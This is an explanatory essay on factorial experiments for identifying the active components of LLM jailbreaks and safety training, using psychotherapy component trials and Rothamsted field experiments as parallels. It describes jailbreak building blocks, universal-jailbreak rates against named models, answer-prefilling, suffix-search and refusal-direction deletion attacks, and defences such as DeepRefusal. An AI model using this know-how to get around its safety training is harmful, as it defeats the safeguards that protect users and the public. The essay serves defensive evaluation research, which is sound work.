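# Identifying the Active Ingredients of Jailbreaks and of Safety Training with Factorial Experiments

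## Jailbreaks, safety training and the question of which part does the work

Companies that release large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give them safety training. This training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, or handle them safely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Both safety training and jailbreaks usually have several components, which can change one another's effects, so removing components one at a time is not enough to establish what each contributes. Factorial experiments address this problem by testing the components in combination.

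The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack intended to get around restrictions on a model's output, so a failed attempt is still a jailbreak. The narrower sense, an input that succeeds in getting around them, is more convenient for counting successes and lets "attack" mean any attempt, successful or not.

### Why both come in bundles

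Safety training is a sequence of steps. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, mostly from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, and after that reinforcement learning from human feedback pushes it towards the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. NIST describes both later steps as ways to curb harmful output. Developers of nearly all leading models also train them on attacks so that they withstand them, which is called adversarial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They often add filters that screen the finished model's inputs and outputs. Developers combine several techniques because each has limitations (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025), a strategy called defence-in-depth, but attackers still succeed at a high rate.

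Attacks can also be divided into parts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collects 67 building blocks, most of them from published papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 support the attack without carrying the request (for instance, by giving the model a persona), 17 change the form of the content by encoding text or turning it into an image, and 6 are follow-up messages for after the model's first reply. Even with at most one change of form per attack, the blocks combine into more than 100 million variants.

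The team could test only a small fraction of these combinations. They ran 1,000 chosen at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer (a tester who plays the attacker) put together by hand. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas of harm. In the July 2026 results, 63 of the random combinations (6%) and 385 of the hand-picked ones (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

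The red-teamer worked from the same 67 blocks and had to spread the attacks evenly over the ones that carry a request, so the gap comes mostly from knowing what to add to those blocks. The counts don't show whether a few strong components or particular pairings explain the gap.

If an attack works only when two components occur together, a defender may only need to block one of them, but if each works alone, the defender has to block both. Evaluators, who probe models for weaknesses, have to pick about a thousand combinations out of millions, and a test set of single techniques will miss an attack that depends on a pairing. Timm and colleagues therefore advise developers to test combined attacks.

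Developers face the same question about their own training recipes. Psychotherapy researchers faced it earlier. In *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, Watkins and Newbold (2020) sort the components of a therapy into active, inert and harmful ones. A training recipe could easily contain all three, and comparing the full recipe with none of it won't show which components are which. Watkins and Newbold point out that when one therapy outperforms another in a trial, nobody can tell which component made the difference, and when the two perform equally well, some component may still have helped.

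### An invented attack with two components

Suppose a researcher tests an attack with two components, A and B, on one model and one set of harmful requests. In experimental design, each component is called a factor, and its settings, absent and present, are its levels. Each combination of levels is a cell, so two factors with two levels each make four cells. For each cell, the researcher records the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. The results below are invented.

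| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| **A absent** | 5% | 10% |
| **A present** | 8% | 60% |

A success rate is hard to interpret without the rule used to count successes. A judge, either a person or an automated system, labels each answer as harmful, refused or other. Timm and colleagues count a success only when three automated scores all pass a threshold: one for compliance, one for relevance to the request, and one for how much of the expected harmful content the answer contains. A looser rule would give higher rates for the same answers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published conclusions about which attack is stronger or which system is safer are based on comparisons of unlike quantities. A factorial experiment avoids part of this problem because all its cells use the same model, requests and counting rule,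 but the judge may still err more often in some cells than in others.

The effect of A depends on whether B is present. A raises the success rate from 5% to 8% (3 percentage points) without B, and from 10% to 60% (50 points) with B. These are A's simple effects, where a simple effect is the effect of one component at a fixed setting of the others. The main effect of A is their average, (3 + 50) / 2 = 26.5 points. B has simple effects of 5 and 52 points and a main effect of 28.5 points.

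The interaction is the amount by which one component's effect changes when the other is present, so it is a difference of differences:

(60 − 10) − (8 − 5) = 47 points.

Starting from B gives the same number, 52 − 5 = 47. If the effects of the two components simply added up, the rate would be the 5% baseline plus 3 points for A and 5 for B, or 13%. The observed rate is 60%, and the 47-point difference is the interaction.

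Statisticians often use half that figure. Frank Yates, whose definitions of these effects are still in use, divided the difference of differences by two, which would make the interaction 23.5. Halving is convenient because adding the interaction to A's main effect, or subtracting it, gives A's simple effects (26.5 + 23.5 = 50 and 26.5 − 23.5 = 3).

The same definitions hold with more components, but each added two-level factor doubles the number of cells. Three factors make 8 cells, and A's main effect is then the average of four simple effects. Ten factors make 1,024 cells. An experiment that covers every cell has a full factorial design. If that is too much work, researchers may run a balanced subset of the cells, called a fractional factorial design, and accept some aliasing, which means that some effects are mixed together and can't be estimated separately.

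### Three meanings of "active ingredient"

Is A an active ingredient of this attack? That depends on which of three questions one has in mind.

A is close to necessary in this bundle, since removing it lowers success from 60% to 10%. It isn't sufficient alone, because by itself it raises success only from 5% to 8%. Averaged over the tested settings of B, A adds 26.5 points, although it adds 3 points without B and 50 points with B.

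Researchers call the removal test leave-one-out ablation and the addition test add-one-in. Each test measures one simple effect per component. A well-known example from psychotherapy is a depression trial by Jacobson and colleagues, in which every version of the therapy kept the same core component.

The tests also give different totals for the effects of A and B. Together, the two components raise success by 55 points. The removal test gives effects of 50 points for A and 52 for B, a total of 102. The addition test gives 3 and 5, a total of 8. The main effects are 26.5 and 28.5, which sum to 55. Algebraically, the main effects sum to the combined effect in every two-by-two experiment of this kind, so the match is not evidence that the components contribute separately.

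The danger of relying on the average is clearer in a second invented attack. Its components, C and D, are substitutes for each other, so either one alone is nearly as effective as both together.

| | Neither | First component alone | Second component alone | Both | Main effect of the first | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A and B** | 5% | 8% | 10% | 60% | 26.5 | 47 |
| **C and D** | 5% | 55% | 57% | 60% | 26.5 | −47 |

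A and C have the same main effect, but completely neutralising A would cut the first attack's success rate from 60% to 10%, while neutralising C would leave the second attack's at 57%. A defender who ranked components by main effect would therefore give equal priority to two safeguards that differ greatly in how much they reduce attack success.

The average also gives equal weight to every tested setting, but real attackers don't use them all equally often. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026) review the statistical literature in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* and cite Brittain and Wittes's 1989 argument that a main effect is useful when the treatments in a trial reflect the range that doctors use in practice. An attacker who has learned that A and B together succeed 60% of the time will use both, and for that attacker A contributes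 50 percentage points. The main effect is more informative about attackers who mix techniques without knowing which ones work, as in the random pool of Timm and colleagues.

### Component and mechanism

An experimenter can't tell from these numbers how a component works. A component is something the experimenter can include or leave out, and a mechanism is the process through which it changes the outcome. Watkins and Newbold illustrate the difference with behavioural activation, the part of cognitive behavioural therapy that gets patients to resume activities. A trial could show that behavioural activation relieves depression without showing whether it does so by changing what patients do or how they think.

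Attack components that change the form of a request raise the same problem. Timm and colleagues mention two ways such a change might help an attacker: the model may have had less safety training on requests in that form, or an external filter may fail to recognise the request. Either could raise the success rate by the same amount, but more safety training would address the first weakness, while a better filter would address the second. Adding the filter as a factor, on in some cells and off in others, would help separate the two explanations. If the component raised the success rate only when the filter was on, it would more likely be working by evading the filter.

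NIST gives two broader accounts of why hand-written jailbreaks succeed. One is competing objectives, where the attacker exploits a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The other is mismatched generalisation, where the attacker uses an input that the model understands from its general training but that its safety training didn't cover. Both accounts are about mechanism, and a large main effect for one component of a prompt is compatible with either. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) investigates components and mechanism separately, varying the components of roleplay prompts in one set of tests and editing the model's internal states in another.

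### Where factorial experiments came from

Factorial experiments developed in agriculture. Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, traced them to the 1852 plans for two fields at Rothamsted, an English research station. On Broadbalk, a wheat field, the estimated effect of any one mineral salt depended mostly on the difference between a single pair of plots. On Hoosfield, which grew barley, the experimenters tested every combination of superphosphate (present or absent), potash (present or absent) and four nitrogen treatments. Almost the whole field therefore contributed to each comparison, and the experimenters could also see how the response to one fertiliser changed with the others.

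Later experimenters found that differences in soil fertility caused large errors, and many retreated to a few simple comparisons that they could repeat. Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted, argued against the maxim that "we must ask Nature few questions, or, ideally, one question, at a time", which he called wholly mistaken in a passage of *The arrangement of field experiments* (Fisher, 1926) that Yates quotes. Yates took the name "factorial design" from Fisher. *The design and analysis of factorial experiments* (Yates, 1937) defines factorial experiments as those that "include all combinations of several different sets of treatments".

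In Yates's 1935 example, peas yielded a total of 317.3 pounds on plots without nitrogen or potash, 365.1 with nitrogen alone, 307.5 with potash alone and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen added 47.8 pounds without potash but only 19.6 with it. Yates observed that, if those figures were right, an experimenter who had put potash on every plot while testing nitrogen would have thought the response to nitrogen trivial, "a seriously erroneous judgment". But the interaction was not statistically significant, and Yates advised using the average effects unless a series of experiments consistently showed the same pattern.

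Medical researchers later adopted the layout for a different purpose, to measure what each treatment does by itself. Walwyn and colleagues trace this use to Peto, who argued in 1978 that one trial of two treatments could answer two questions with the resources needed for one. In the ISIS-2 trial, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The investigators assumed that the drugs did not interact, which let them use all the patients for both comparisons, and the two effects did appear to be additive. If treatments do not interact, the main effect of each equals its effect alone. An analyst who made the same assumption about the invented attack would report that A alone adds 26.5 points, although it actually adds 3.

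## Psychotherapy trials that take treatments apart

Psychotherapy researchers use two kinds of component study to find out which parts of a treatment work. A dismantling study compares a full treatment with a version that lacks one or more components. An additive study compares an existing treatment with the same treatment plus a new component.

Dismantling and additive studies are hard to tell apart on paper, because in both, one group of patients gets a component and another doesn't, while everything else stays the same. Ahn and Wampold (2001), in *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, quote the psychologist Borkovec's remark that the label depends partly on the direction of the investigator's reasoning. An additive study adds the new component to a treatment that already works, and measures its simple effect with the other components present. Neither kind of study shows what a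 component does alone, unlike the add-one-in ablation of the invented attack, which starts from a bare baseline.

### Three versions of one therapy

The best-known dismantling study examined cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression. The therapy has three main components. Behavioural activation gets patients to resume activities, cognitive restructuring teaches them to notice and question automatic negative thoughts, and schema work addresses the deeper beliefs that are supposed to cause those thoughts. Aaron Beck and colleagues, who developed the therapy, held that patients improve because of the work on beliefs.

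Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996) tested that theory in *A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression*. They randomly assigned 150 outpatients with major depression, about 50 to each arm, to behavioural activation alone, behavioural activation with cognitive restructuring, or the full therapy. The same four experienced cognitive therapists delivered all three versions and kept closely to the protocols, although they clearly favoured the full therapy. The full therapy did no better than either reduced version at the end of treatment or six months later. Behavioural activation alone even changed patients' negative thinking as much as the full therapy did.

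The trial covered only three of the eight possible cells, but many readers concluded from it that behavioural activation is the ingredient that matters. The trial also helped revive interest in purely behavioural treatments.

| Behavioural activation | Cognitive restructuring | Schema work | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | Absent | No |
| Absent | Absent | Present | No |
| Absent | Present | Absent | No |
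| Absent | Present | Present | No |
| Present | Absent | Absent | **Yes** |
| Present | Absent | Present | No |
| Present | Present | Absent | **Yes** |
| Present | Present | Present | **Yes** |

The main effect of cognitive restructuring is made up of four simple effects, and the trial measured only one of them: the effect with behavioural activation present and schema work absent. It also measured only one simple effect of schema work, with both other components present. It measured none for behavioural activation, because every patient received it. Watkins and Newbold use the trial to show why dismantling studies can't estimate main effects. An analyst could make up for the missing combinations only by assuming that the components don't interact, and whether they interact is one of the things a component study should find out.

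To show that behavioural activation is sufficient, the researchers would have needed a cell with no components, since some depressed patients recover without treatment. To show that it is necessary, they would have needed a cell without it. Cognitive restructuring alone might have worked just as well, which would make the two substitutes, like C and D in the second invented attack. Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, likewise argues that the results don't necessarily show that behavioural activation is the essential component. He adds that much of the improvement in therapy comes early, so whichever component therapists deliver first will look the most effective, and a later one will look dispensable.

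### What the component studies add up to

Later researchers pooled the component studies and expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. Here a positive d means the version with more components did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

Ahn and Wampold searched the 1990s issues of four journals and found 20 studies with 27 usable comparisons. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, searched more widely and collected 66 studies published between 1980 and 2010, with 3,244 participants. They analysed the additive and dismantling studies separately and included follow-up results. Their figures below are for the problem each treatment targeted, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

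| Analysis | d at end of treatment | d at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Ahn and Wampold, both designs (27 comparisons) | −0.20 (−0.54 to 0.15) | Not examined |
| Bell and colleagues, additive (34 studies; 32 at follow-up) | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |
| Bell and colleagues, dismantling (30 studies; 19 at follow-up) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |

Adding a component helped a little, and removing one made no detectable difference. This is odd because both designs make the same comparison. The difference between their results at the end of treatment may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap. It may also arise because, as Bell and colleagues point out, researchers add components they believe in and may remove ones they suspect are useless. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies tested eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a trauma therapy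 in which patients move their eyes from side to side while recalling the trauma. Many of these ten seemed designed to debunk the eye movements, but leaving all ten out hardly changed the average effect (d = 0.01 for the other 20).

Extra therapy time doesn't explain the additive result either. The effect at the end of treatment was 0.143 in studies that gave the new component in additional sessions and 0.145 in studies that kept the total time equal. The advantage grew after treatment ended because patients who had received the extra component kept improving, while the others stayed about the same.

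### Specific factors, common factors and small trials

These numbers matter to an old dispute about whether therapy works mainly through specific factors or common factors. Specific factors are the techniques that distinguish one therapy from another, such as cognitive restructuring. Common factors are features that all therapies share, such as a good relationship with the therapist, hope, and a convincing explanation of the symptoms. If common factors produce most of the benefit, therapists' training should focus more on them and less on technique.

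Ahn and Wampold argued that the benefits of therapy come from common factors. If specific ingredients were responsible, they reasoned, removing one considered critical in theory should consistently reduce the benefit, and it didn't. They found no sign that the effect truly varied between studies, so they treated the occasional positive results as chance findings.

The design of component studies weakens this argument because, as Bell and colleagues note, no group receives only common factors. The reduced treatment still contains specific techniques, which may make up for the missing one. A positive result is therefore evidence for a specific factor, but a null result favours neither specific nor common factors.

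The other weakness is sample size. A trial that finds no significant difference shows that two treatments are equivalent only if it was large enough to detect a difference that matters. Watkins and Newbold cite an estimate that the smallest clinically important difference for depression is d = 0.24, and that detecting it takes 274 participants per condition. The studies in the 2013 meta-analysis averaged 23 per condition, enough to reliably detect only effects of 0.84 or more, which is larger than the usual difference between therapy and a placebo (0.48). Jacobson's trial had 50 patients in each arm, which is still far too few. Even if it had found a difference of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about −0.4 to 0.4.

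Pooling the studies largely solves the problem of small samples. Both intervals for dismantling studies in the table lie below 0.24, so the average removed component probably contributed less than the smallest difference that matters clinically. But this average covers many components and disorders, and it could be this low even if a few of the components were useful. Tests for variation between studies have little power to detect this when the studies are so small, as Ahn and Wampold acknowledge of their own test. Pooling also doesn't fix the weakness in the studies' design, since each still compares a package with a slightly smaller one.

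### IMPROVE-2: seven components in 32 combinations

Edward Watkins's group at the University of Exeter ran a trial that varied the components independently. Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2016), in *Implementing multifactorial psychotherapy research in online virtual environments (IMPROVE-2)*, set out the plan. They divided internet-delivered CBT, which patients work through online with a therapist's support, into seven components:

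- activity scheduling, to give patients more rewarding experiences;
- absorption training, to bring them into more direct contact with what is rewarding;
- functional analysis, to identify the cues that set off avoidance and brooding, and to practise other responses;
- thought challenging, to reduce negative thinking;
- concreteness training, to counter the habit of overgeneralising;
- relaxation, to lower physical tension;
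- self-compassion training, to activate feelings of safety and calm.

A full factorial design would have needed 128 cells. The team used a fractional design with 32, chosen so that each component was present in 16 cells and absent in the other 16. This design required them to assume that interactions among three or more components were negligible, and they could estimate only some of the pairwise interactions.

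IMPROVE-2 randomised 767 adults with depression, and its factorial design used every patient to estimate every main effect. Each main effect therefore compared about 383 people who had a component with about 383 who didn't. Seven separate two-arm trials with 274 patients per arm would have needed 3,836 patients. Online delivery also kept the components separate, whereas a therapist who improvises might mix them.

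*Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (Watkins, Newbold and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The main outcome was the score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and participants needed at least 10 points to enter the trial. On average, scores had fallen by 7.79 points at the end of treatment and by 8.63 points at the six-month follow-up, which 506 people (66%) completed.

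Almost none of this improvement depended on which components a patient received. Six of the seven had no significant main effect at either time. Their largest differences were 0.09 points at the end of treatment (functional analysis) and 0.18 points at six months (relaxation). The 2016 plan had cited a prediction that components like functional analysis, which target depressive habits, would have the largest lasting effect.

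Absorption training was the exception. At six months, patients who had received it scored 0.54 points lower than those who hadn't (90% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.97), a small difference compared with the total improvement of more than eight points. At the end of treatment, they had scored slightly higher, though not significantly. The six-month result would narrowly pass the usual 5% significance test, but in a trial of seven components that all do nothing, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. Healio's *Only absorption component of cognitive behavioral therapy effective in reducing depression* (2023) states the finding more strongly in its headline than the researchers it quotes, who said absorption "may have uniquely contributed".

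Watkins and colleagues attribute the improvement to some mixture of recovery that would have happened anyway, general features of therapy such as positive expectations, and features that all the CBT components share, such as structure and making active plans. The trial can't separate these explanations because it had no untreated cell, which the team left out partly to make the trial suit a working clinical service.

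Its absence also leaves room for a less obvious explanation, which is that any one of the seven components may be enough to produce the full benefit, with further ones adding nothing. Every patient in IMPROVE-2 received at least one component, and most received three or four. Patients in all 32 cells would then do equally well, and all seven main effects would be zero, even though each component worked by itself. A factorial experiment can't detect that components substitute for one another if it leaves out the cell where all of them are missing.

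A second factorial trial gave a similar result. In *Long-Term Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy on Depression Prevention*, university students' PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 1.77 to 1.97 points after 52 weeks, whichever components they received. This trial also measured the skills each component was meant to teach, and those didn't differ between the groups either. So the null result may mean that the skills don't protect students from depression, or that the lessons didn't give students more skill than they would have had otherwise. Morimoto, Lindbergh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Ingredients in Digital Cognitive Interventions*, describe the same ambiguity in research on computerised brain training. They recommend that trials measure whether a component changed its intended target as well as whether patients got better.

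### The trouble with placebo therapy

Researchers could measure common factors directly if they could give patients a convincing imitation of therapy without its techniques. A placebo pill can look and taste like the real drug without containing the active chemical, but a placebo therapy has to reproduce the attention, the hope and the plausible explanation, and if it does that well, it starts to become a real therapy. Blinding is even harder. Locher, Gaab and Blease (2018), in *When a Placebo Is Not a Placebo*, argue that in talking therapies it seems impossible to keep patients and therapists from knowing which treatment they are taking part in.

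According to a meta-analysis that Watkins and Newbold cite, therapies beat placebos that differed from them in structure, such as the number of sessions or the therapist's training, but had a negligible advantage over placebos with matching structure. Poorly matched controls are also a problem in trials of computerised treatments. Brain-training trials often use commercial games as controls, and Morimoto and colleagues complain that these match the real program on time spent but differ in difficulty, rewards or feedback.

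Some researchers have varied the common factors instead. In one experiment that Locher and colleagues describe, two groups of healthy volunteers did the same online writing exercise, but the experimenters told only one group that it would improve their mood in the long run, and only that group showed a lasting drop in negative feelings. In another experiment, patients with panic disorder learned breathing exercises that either raised or lowered the carbon dioxide in their breath. Both worked equally well, and the experimenters attributed this to common factors in how they had delivered the exercises.

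A factorial trial can detect a component's specific effect without anyone having to invent a fake therapy. In IMPROVE-2, the 16 cells with relaxation and the 16 without it had the same website, therapist contact and general rationale, and both sets contained a balanced mix of the other components. Each set therefore served as a matched control for the other. However, the design can't measure how much the shared features contribute.

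### Estimating components across many trials

Few research teams can recruit 767 patients, but hundreds of trials already compare one treatment package with another. Component network meta-analysis uses those trials to estimate what each component adds. *Towards person-centered care in global mental health* (Papola and Patel, 2025) explains that the method first compares the randomised groups within each trial and then pools those comparisons across trials.

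The simplest version assumes that each component has a fixed effect and that the effect of a package is the sum of its components' effects. When a trial compares two packages, the effects of the components they share cancel out, so the difference in outcomes estimates the effect of the components they don't share. Jacobson's trial would help estimate the effects of cognitive restructuring and schema work, but not of behavioural activation, because all its patients received it. That estimate has to come from trials where only some patients did.

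The additive assumption is wrong for the first invented attack, so the model's estimates depend on which combinations researchers happened to test. Suppose one study compares the combination of A and B with no attack and finds a gain of 55 percentage points, and another tests B alone and finds a gain of 5. The additive model estimates A's effect as the remaining 50. If the second study had instead tested A alone and found a gain of 3, the model would have estimated A's effect as 3 and B's as 52. Another version of the model includes interaction terms, but estimating them requires trials of enough different combinations.

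Both versions also need a list of components that covers everything in every package and defines each component, such as relaxation, the same way in every trial. The trials must also be similar apart from the components they test. Although patients are randomly assigned within each trial, components aren't randomly assigned to trials, so packages that include relaxation may differ from other packages in ways the list doesn't capture.

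*Components and Delivery Formats of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* uses the method to estimate how individual components relate to fatigue at the end of follow-up, typically about 48 weeks. Cognitive restructuring was associated with a 2.69-point reduction in fatigue (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 4.32), relaxation with an increase of 3.98 points (0.55 to 7.41), and problem-solving with an increase of 4.50 points (0.55 to 8.45). The estimates changed little when the researchers left out small trials or those with a high risk of bias. If these estimates are right, the standard package contains parts that make some patients worse, which a trial of the whole package could not show. But they come from comparisons between trials, and a factorial trial of the same components would be a much stronger test.

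### How far the comparison with language models goes

Like therapies, jailbreaks and safety training combine several components, and their designers usually have a theory about which one produces the effect. A jailbreak researcher who starts with a full attack and removes one component at a time is running a dismantling study. As in Jacobson's trial, if removing a component makes no difference, that component may be inert, or another may compensate for its absence.

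Experiments on jailbreaks and safety training also face the placebo problem. If an attack wraps a harmful request in a persona, deleting the persona also shortens the prompt and changes the request's position, so any fall in the success rate could come from those changes. The experimenter can replace the persona with neutral text of the same length, but that text may have an effect of its own. Similarly, if a developer leaves out one set of training examples, the model gets less training overall, and if the developer fills the gap with other examples, those may change the model too. The common-factors dispute also has a counterpart here, since a persona might work because of its content or because any long, unusual preamble would have the same effect.

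The biggest difference from jailbreak experiments is that a patient who has learned to challenge negative thoughts can't unlearn it before the next condition. Each patient therefore normally belongs to one cell, and researchers have to compare different people. IMPROVE-2 had about 24 patients per cell. A language model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations starts each one from the same state, so an experimenter could send the same 767 requests through all 32 cells, collect 24,544 answers and compare the answers to each request across cells. A jailbreak researcher could also fill the equivalent of the five cells missing from Jacobson's trial with little more than extra computing time. There is no clinical reason to leave out the cell with no components, which here is just the bare request.

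However, more answers from one model don't show whether another model would respond the same way. A thousand requests to the same model are closer to a thousand measurements of one patient than to a trial with a thousand patients. A model can also be reset easily when testing prompts, but to test the components of safety training, a developer has to train a separate model for each combination of components.

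The other big difference is that adaptive attackers change their attacks to suit the defence, whereas depression doesn't change because someone has published a trial of its treatment. If a component of therapy helped last year's patients, it will probably help similar patients next year. But a filter that neutralises component A of the first invented attack may not help at all once attackers switch from A and B to C and D.

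## Safety studies that change one component at a time

Papers that propose a new way to make models safer usually include an ablation table. The top row gives results for the full method, and each row below gives results with one component removed or changed. The columns are outcomes, such as the success rates of several attacks and scores on tests of general ability.

A leave-one-out table for k components needs k + 1 cells, one for the full set and one for each of the k versions that lack a single component. An add-one-in table needs the same number, one for the bare baseline and one for each of the k versions that contain a single component. Either table measures only one simple effect per component, but a component in a set of seven has 64 simple effects, one for each combination of the other six.

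Some researchers add components one at a time and keep each one as they add the next. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) calls this "add-one-in". The credit each component gets depends on the order in which the components are added, although the table looks like a fair division because the steps always sum to the full method's gain. In the first invented attack, A gets 3 of the 55 percentage points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second.

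Researchers can also replace a component with a simpler one instead of deleting it. Krishnamachari considers replacement the most rigorous kind of ablation when the component has a natural counterpart.

### Two ways to score zero

Suppose one developer protects a model with a request filter and an answer filter, and each stops the same attacks on its own. Another developer uses a detector that flags harmful requests and a rule that makes the model refuse flagged requests. Neither has any effect without the other. The attack success rates below are invented, and the effects are in percentage points.

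| Pair of defences | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Leave-one-out effect of each | Add-one-in effect of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request filter and answer filter | 60% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 | −50 |
| Detector and refusal rule | 60% | 60% | 60% | 10% | −50 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gives both filters a score of zero because when either one is removed, the other still stops the attacks. A developer who deleted both filters because of those scores would raise the attack success rate to 60%. Add-one-in has the opposite problem with the detector and the rule. A developer who tested each idea alone on an unprotected model would discard both.

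When two components help only in combination, removing either one from the full set shows a loss. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore go a little too far in arguing, in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, that neither form reveals such a pair. But the loss doesn't show whether the two depend on each other. If removing either of two defences raised the attack success rate from 10% to 30%, the rate with neither could be 30% (they work only together) or 50% (their effects add up).

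With two or three components, the leave-one-out and add-one-in tables together cover every cell of the full factorial design, so a researcher who has run both can already compute every interaction. With four components they cover 10 of the 16 cells, and with seven only 16 of 128.

### A matched pair and a mismatched pair

OpenAI's study of safe-completion training shows how much a comparison's result depends on what it holds fixed. The company's older method, refusal training, teaches a model to comply fully with requests it classifies as acceptable and to refuse the rest. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could come from a legitimate user or a malicious one. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's answer. The model may give general information and leave out operational detail. The reward in reinforcement learning is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score,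 each between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The models in the matched pair had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and remaining post-training data, all similar to those of OpenAI's o4-mini. The production pair was o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in architecture, data and general capability. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

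| | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched pair:** answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| **Matched pair:** judged more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| **Production pair:** answers rated safe | 85% | 90% |
| **Production pair:** judged more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The matched pair estimates the simple effect of replacing refusal training with safe-completion training in an o4-mini-like recipe. In that recipe, the change made answers much more helpful and slightly safer. The production pair estimates the combined effect of this change and every other difference between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, not the simple effect of any one component.

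The two pairs gave similar results in the table, but they differed more when an automated grader scored answers to about 9,000 prompts, so the second pair doesn't simply confirm the first. On openly malicious prompts, the matched models were about equally safe, while GPT-5 Thinking was 10 percentage points safer than o3. Either other improvements in GPT-5 account for most of those 10 points, or safe-completion training works better in a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues favour the second explanation and call the method "especially well-suited to stronger models". Testing for this interaction between training method and model would take a two-by-two design, and the study lacks one of the models needed, a version of GPT-5 Thinking with refusal training.

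Even the matched pair of models differs in more than one component. Safe-completion training adds partial answers to the examples of compliance and refusal used in supervised fine-tuning, and it also changes the reward in reinforcement learning. Either change could account for most of the gain in helpfulness. To find out, researchers would have to train two more models, each with only one of the changes.

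### DeepRefusal and its missing cells

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a more conventional ablation table for DeepRefusal, a training recipe for open models that adds two components to ordinary refusal training. The first is a set of examples in which the answer has already begun harmfully and the model has to break off and refuse. The second uses the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals. Deleting this pattern while the model is running tends to make it comply with harmful requests. DeepRefusal deletes the pattern at random points during training and still trains the model to refuse, so the model has to learn to refuse by other means.

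The ablation table compares the full recipe with three variants on Llama-3-8B. One variant leaves out the interrupted-answer examples, which gives their simple effect with deletion present. The other two keep both components and change only how the recipe picks the direction. One chooses a separate direction for each layer, and the other recomputes the direction throughout training. An attacker who deletes the refusal direction succeeds 77.4% of the time against the variant with separate directions, compared with 0.2% against the full recipe.

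No row removes the deletion component, although it is the paper's main idea. Jacobson's depression trial had the same gap, since every patient received behavioural activation. But Xie and colleagues test the missing conditions elsewhere in the paper, where ordinary refusal training, with and without the interrupted-answer examples, serves as a rival method on the same training set. Together, the two tables give a complete two-by-two design. The figures are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

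| Kind of attack | Neither component | Interrupted answers only | Deletion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search for a suffix to the request | 62% | 50% | 50% | 2% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 82.7% | 3.0% | 83.7% | 0.4% |
| Attacker deletes the refusal direction | 83.5% | 77.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Against the automated search, adding either component to the baseline lowers the success rate by 12 points, and removing either from the full recipe raises it by 48 points, so the interaction is −36 points. The team ran this attack on only 100 requests, so a figure near 50% could be off by about 10 points in either direction. That much sampling error is unlikely to explain a 36-point interaction, although retraining the models might also shift the numbers.

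The results differ for the other two attacks. The interrupted-answer examples provide almost all of the protection when the attacker supplies the start of the answer, and the deletion component provides almost all of it when the attacker deletes the refusal direction. Which component of DeepRefusal is active therefore depends on the attack, even for one model.

A component's measured effect also varies between models. Removing the deletion component raises the automated search's success rate by 48 points on Llama 3, 32 on Mistral, 14 on Llama 2 and only 2 on Gemma. On Gemma, the interrupted-answer examples alone had already cut the rate from 40% to 2%, so adding deletion could lower it by at most 2 more points. A team that ran the leave-one-out ablation only on Gemma might have dropped the component that mattered most on Llama 3.

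The choice of baseline also affects how large a gain looks. On Llama 3, ordinary refusal training raised the automated search's success rate from 24% to 62%. With the full recipe, the rate was 2%, which is 60 points lower than with refusal training but only 22 points lower than for the starting model.

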